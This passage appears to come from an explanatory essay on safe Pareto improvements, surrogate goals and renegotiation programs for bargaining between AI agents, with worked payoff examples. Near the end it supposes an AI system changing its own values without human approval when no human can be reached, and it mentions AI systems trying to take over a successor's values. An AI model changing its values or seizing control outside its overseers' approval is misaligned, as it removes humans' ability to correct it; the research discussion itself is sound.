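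Samin's method partly answers this question. If Bob accepts each offer with the same probability whether or not he has looked, Alice gains nothing by demanding more when he looks. But she has to believe that this is his policy, and DiGiovanni doubts that agents' past behaviour would settle such questions. Bob may have made his earlier decisions when less was at stake, and he may have changed his beliefs about other agents since.

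In the 2023 essay, DiGiovanni also argued that an agent might refuse to use Yudkowsky's lists even if it understood them. His example is an AI system that is confident its opponent will back down. If the system agrees to use the lists, its opponent will know the worst outcome is no longer possible and may demand more. The opponent could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the agreement.

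## Can agents keep their demands but limit the damage when they clash?

An agent that refuses at random has to decide what share is fair, and two agents that decide differently lose part of the pie each time they meet. They could instead make the same demands as before and arrange for a clash to do less harm. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over a territory. They hold a lottery that gives each party the same chance of winning the territory as it would have had in the war, so both avoid the fighting without giving up any expected gains.

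Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call such arrangements safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds whatever the original strategies were. In their model, each player sends a representative to play a game on its behalf. The players trust their representatives' skill but can't assign probabilities to how they will play. Before the game, the players can jointly tell them to use only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently. Suppose this creates a new game with the same structure as the old one, in which each outcome is better for everyone than its counterpart in the old game. If the representatives would play both games in the same way, the players gain no matter which strategies the representatives choose.

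### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra aim that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that aim instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* calls the extra aim a "honeypot".

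Suppose the baron has an old oak in his park. The countess doesn't care about it, but he is fond of it, and felling it would lower his payoff by 99, compared with 100 for revealing the affair. The scheme then works as follows:

1. The countess changes herself so that she minds the felling of the oak as much as she minds exposure, and is just as willing to pay to prevent it.
2. The baron foresees this and compares the two threats. Each is equally likely to get him 10, but he loses slightly less if a threat against the oak fails, so he threatens the oak.
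3. If she pays, the result is the same as before. If she refuses, he fells the oak and her secret is safe.

If 5 per cent of countesses refuse, the baron averages 4.55 instead of 4.5. The countess loses an average of 9.5 instead of 14.5, judged by her original goals.

The felling must still harm the baron almost as much as revealing the affair would. If it lowered his payoff by only 1, he would profit from threatening unless more than about 91 per cent of countesses refused, compared with 9.1 per cent when the threat was to reveal the affair, so he would threaten far more often. A surrogate goal therefore prevents the target's loss from a failed threat but hardly any of the threatener's.

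The countess can keep caring about the same things as long as she commits to yielding to threats against the oak as readily as to equally credible threats of exposure that would harm the baron very slightly more. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) calls this concession equivalence.

The scheme can make the target pay more, and *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) estimates the payment with the Nash bargaining solution. Let T be the target's loss if the threatener carries out the threat, C the threatener's loss, and α the threat's credibility, from 0 to 1. The payment R maximises (αT - R)(αC + R), which gives R = α(T - C)/2. For a fully credible threat of exposure, T and C are both 100, so the countess pays nothing. If the baron threatens to fell the oak instead, she pays 0.5 if felling it would lower his payoff by 99,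 and 25 if it would lower it by only 50.

She would therefore like the oak to be only a slightly better target for him than the affair. But she may not know how fond he is of the oak. If he would miss it more than he minds a scandal, he will keep threatening to reveal the affair. If he would hardly miss it, she has made herself easier to extort. Baumann names this kind of private information as one of two key obstacles in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*.

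### Renegotiation programs

The other main form leaves the agents' goals alone. A renegotiation program contains the agent's original policy, called its default, and a rule for proposing something better. In the simplest version, it runs like this:

1. It checks whether the other side's program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults.
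3. If that outcome is wasteful, each program proposes another outcome that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the proposals match, both sides carry them out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

To apply this to the punishment policies in the pie example, suppose each program proposes that both sides enforce their allowances but neither retaliates. The figures follow from the earlier model, not from a published source.

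| Demands | Retaliation rate | Payoffs under the original policies | Payoffs after renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 and 51 | 0.5 | 47 and 47 | 49 and 49 |
| 51 and 51 | 0.9 | 31 and 31 | 49 and 49 |
| 51 and 70 | 0.5 | 9 and 28 | 30 and 49 |
| 70 and 70 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 30 and 30 |

In every row, each side ends up with what it would have got by accepting the other's demand in full. Neither has changed its demand or its view of what is fair. An opponent whose program doesn't renegotiate still faces the full retaliation.

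DiGiovanni gives a more drastic example, in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half of the influence over those values. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still come into conflict, but each tries to take over without using the device.

### How much can renegotiation guarantee?

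Two sides that both want to renegotiate may propose different improvements. If both demand 70 and would otherwise get nothing, each could propose a 60-40 split in its own favour. They would then face the original bargaining problem again.

DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid this by having each program name a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to choose an outcome from the overlap. Suppose neither side can use more than 70 of the 100 units. Then every efficient division, meaning one that wastes nothing, gives each side at least 30. Each side adds to its set every outcome that gives itself at least 30 and the other side exactly 30. The only outcome that both sides add is 30 each.

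Under certain assumptions, an agent provably never expects to lose by adding these outcomes, even if its beliefs about the other side are badly wrong. If both sides add them, each gets at least the worst payoff it could get from an efficient agreement, which is what it would get by fully conceding to the other's demands.

"Fully" here means up to the most the other side could want, which may be more than it asked for. If either side could use the whole pie, conceding everything would leave nothing, so the theorem would guarantee only that neither side ends up below zero. For the baron and the countess, the worst possible outcome is 0 for him and -10 for her, instead of -100 each. She might throw the 10 into a river, leaving her no better off than if she had paid and him no better off than if he had never threatened her.

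The main assumptions are:

- The agents choose their programs independently and know each other's payoffs.
- Each program can read the other exactly, including how it would have responded to different programs, and both always finish running.
- An agent that expects to do equally well with or without an extra option to renegotiate includes it.
- Each agent is certain that an opponent that doesn't renegotiate will treat it exactly as it would have treated its default.
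- Each agent is certain that if it adds the outcomes described above, the other side's only response will be to accept some of them too.
- If the agents add outcomes that are at least as good for both sides as the current choice, the shared rule never picks something worse for either.

The two assumptions about certainty exclude agents that punish others for being willing to renegotiate, which is a serious restriction when the problem is retaliation. DiGiovanni's agenda defends these assumptions by supposing that an agent offers its fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder because of it. An opponent that did so would lose the fallback that gave it a reason to bargain harder.

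The agenda also records objections. Agents may respond only to crude facts about each other, such as whether the other side renegotiates at all, for fear that using more detailed information will make them exploitable. An agent that doesn't renegotiate might then make harsher demands of those that do. The 2024 program also offers its fallback to anyone who renegotiates, no matter how aggressively, so an opponent has little to lose by pushing harder. DiGiovanni thinks this would be easy to fix but hasn't confirmed it.

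The floor can't be much higher because a more generous fallback would reward holding out. Suppose the second side might have settled for 30, leaving 70 for the first. If the first side also announces that it would accept the second getting 40, the second has a reason to hold out for 40 instead, so the first has a reason not to announce this.

More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help either. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two agents that each expect the other to concede almost everything by the last round, so each makes only a tiny concession per round and they finish barely above the floor.

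### Promises that others can check

A program that reads its opponent's code can see in advance whether the opponent will keep to an arrangement, but people and institutions usually have to check afterwards. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements based on promises that an observer can check by watching how the players act. They argue that a promise almost has to be checkable in this way for a court or other outsider to enforce it. Players may also keep such a promise to protect their reputations.

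A simple promise of this sort is to give up certain actions, as in disarmament. Players can also settle a dispute with a token game, in which they only announce actions. They promise beforehand which real outcome they will carry out for each combination of announcements. In the paper's example of a dispute over a seaway, a payoff of v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2 in the token game. This is an improvement whenever v is below 5. For example, a payoff of 0 becomes 2 and a payoff of 4 becomes 4.4. Because the change preserves the structure of the game, the players can be expected to announce whatever they would otherwise have done. If they can credibly reveal their default behaviour, they can also promise outcomes based directly on that behaviour. Finding out whether a suitable improvement exists is easy in some of these settings and computationally hard in others.

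Agents in an acausal bargain can't watch each other afterwards, and no shared court can enforce their promises. A promise to renegotiate is therefore only as reliable as each side's model of the other, and that model has to cover what the other would have done in different circumstances. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might be easier to verify, because the other side might only need to check that the agent's goals have changed.

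### Cheaper clashes and larger demands

Safe Pareto improvements leave nobody worse off if the original strategies stay the same. But agents that expect clashes to do less harm may choose more aggressive strategies, much as people with insurance may take more risks.

In the earlier example, agents either commit to demanding 70 out of 100 or stay flexible, and two committed agents who meet get nothing. The table adds a fallback for these two agents and shows the share of agents who commit once no agent can gain by switching. Like the earlier figures, these are an extension of the example, not a published result.

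| Each agent's payoff if both commit | Share who commit | Encounters that end in a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 per cent | 16 per cent | 42 |
| 10 | 50 per cent | 25 per cent | 40 |
| 20 | 67 per cent | 44 per cent | 36.7 |
| 30 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 30 |

If the share of agents who commit had stayed at 40 per cent, a fallback of 30 would have raised the average payoff from 42 to 46.8. But with that fallback, an agent that commits gets 70 units instead of 50 against a flexible agent, and against a committed agent it gets 30 whether or not it commits. Everyone therefore commits and gets 30, which is less than the average of 42 when clashes destroyed everything.

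An agent might therefore refuse to renegotiate, to keep greedy demands risky. This works only if others foresee the refusal when they choose their demands. If two agents have already committed to demanding 70 and one refuses to renegotiate, both get nothing instead of 30. Refusing is thus a form of punishment, with the same weakness as the punishments it is meant to replace.

DiGiovanni's agenda proposes two conditions that might reassure a counterpart. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demand as it would have made if the counterpart hadn't taken part. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demand as it would have made if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't take part. An agent might demand 60 per cent of a pie from everyone, but only because it expects most of them to take part. If it would have demanded 50 per cent from a counterpart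 it knew wouldn't take part, it satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

Agents that choose their programs independently and use the 2024 programs automatically satisfy participation independence, because neither can react to the other's decision to take part. But the agents in the last row of the table, who all demand 70 from everybody, satisfy it too. Foreknowledge independence would keep the share who commit at 40 per cent and secure the average of 46.8. DiGiovanni is less sure how to justify this condition in general, although it ensures that adopting the scheme can't increase conflict with agents who don't use it. It also looks harder to verify, because it concerns what an agent would have demanded if it had believed something else.

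### What agents decide first

A surrogate goal may satisfy foreknowledge independence more easily, provided the agent adopts it before making any demands. Once the countess minds losing the oak as much as being exposed, she has as much reason as before to avoid a clash. But if she decides how firmly to bargain before adopting the surrogate goal, knowing that she will adopt it later, she can be reckless because her original goals are no longer at risk. Oesterheld has raised a similar worry about someone who plans to give an AI system surrogate goals in 20 years and, because of that plan, makes many other decisions differently in the meantime.

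Oesterheld has also identified what he calls a gap in the justification for these schemes. A scheme that improves on an agent's default may still be worse than some alternative. The oak surrogate goal is better for the countess than usually paying to prevent exposure. But if she can rewrite her goals, she could also make herself never pay, which would be better still if the baron foresaw it, so she needs a reason to choose the surrogate goal instead. The 2024 paper responds by looking for a change that improves on any program, so that an agent can first choose its preferred policy and then add renegotiation to it. This answers the objection as far as the paper's assumptions hold, but the choice of policy still depends on the fallback.

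Early commitments may also rule these schemes out by accident. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have avoided this by letting the system adopt surrogate goals without approval when no human can be reached. DiGiovanni expects advanced systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on.

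For this reason the Center on Long-Term Risk has started testing current AI models. The planned tests check whether a model endorses commitments that would rule these schemes out, fails to suggest a scheme where one is clearly advisable, or misunderstands how they work. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes the method and what should count as an unambiguous failure. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on the first tests of commitments but gives no figures. DiGiovanni's impression in the April agenda was that models mostly reasoned poorly about the subject, even with plenty of background material, though they helped with some tasks. He expected clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts and was unsure how much the results would reveal about later systems.

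### A delay before commitments bind

Agents could also limit the damage by giving themselves time to notice a clash. Under one proposal, they register their commitments in a shared system, and no commitment binds until a fixed period has passed. During that period, each agent decides whether to confirm or withdraw its commitment. An agent that registered later may make its decision depend on an earlier agent's decision, but not the other way round.

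Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken both commit to going straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets -20 and the other gets 10. If they crash, both get -100. Alice registers her commitment one second after the start, and Bob registers his a second later, before he has seen hers. Each then has a minute to reconsider. Alice confirms, while Bob decides to withdraw if she has confirmed. Alice therefore gets 10 and Bob gets -20, whereas they would have crashed if both commitments had been binding immediately.

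The drivers seal their decisions so that nobody can open them until the deadline. Otherwise, each would race to prove that they were going to confirm. A driver could still get around this by announcing a decision publicly and having a trusted go-between seal it, which would make the announcement believable before the deadline. Bob may also confirm regardless of what Alice does, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. And either driver could make a binding commitment outside the system, so the delay works only if nearly everyone uses the same system and outside commitments are harder to make or less credible.

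Even if the system works perfectly, it rewards whoever registers first, so agents would still race to commit, though the race would do less harm. Two agents that never communicate would have no such system, so neither would know which of them should withdraw. An agent could still decide on its own to withdraw its demand whenever it predicted a clash from its model of the other side, but DiGiovanni notes that others might then exploit it by demanding more.
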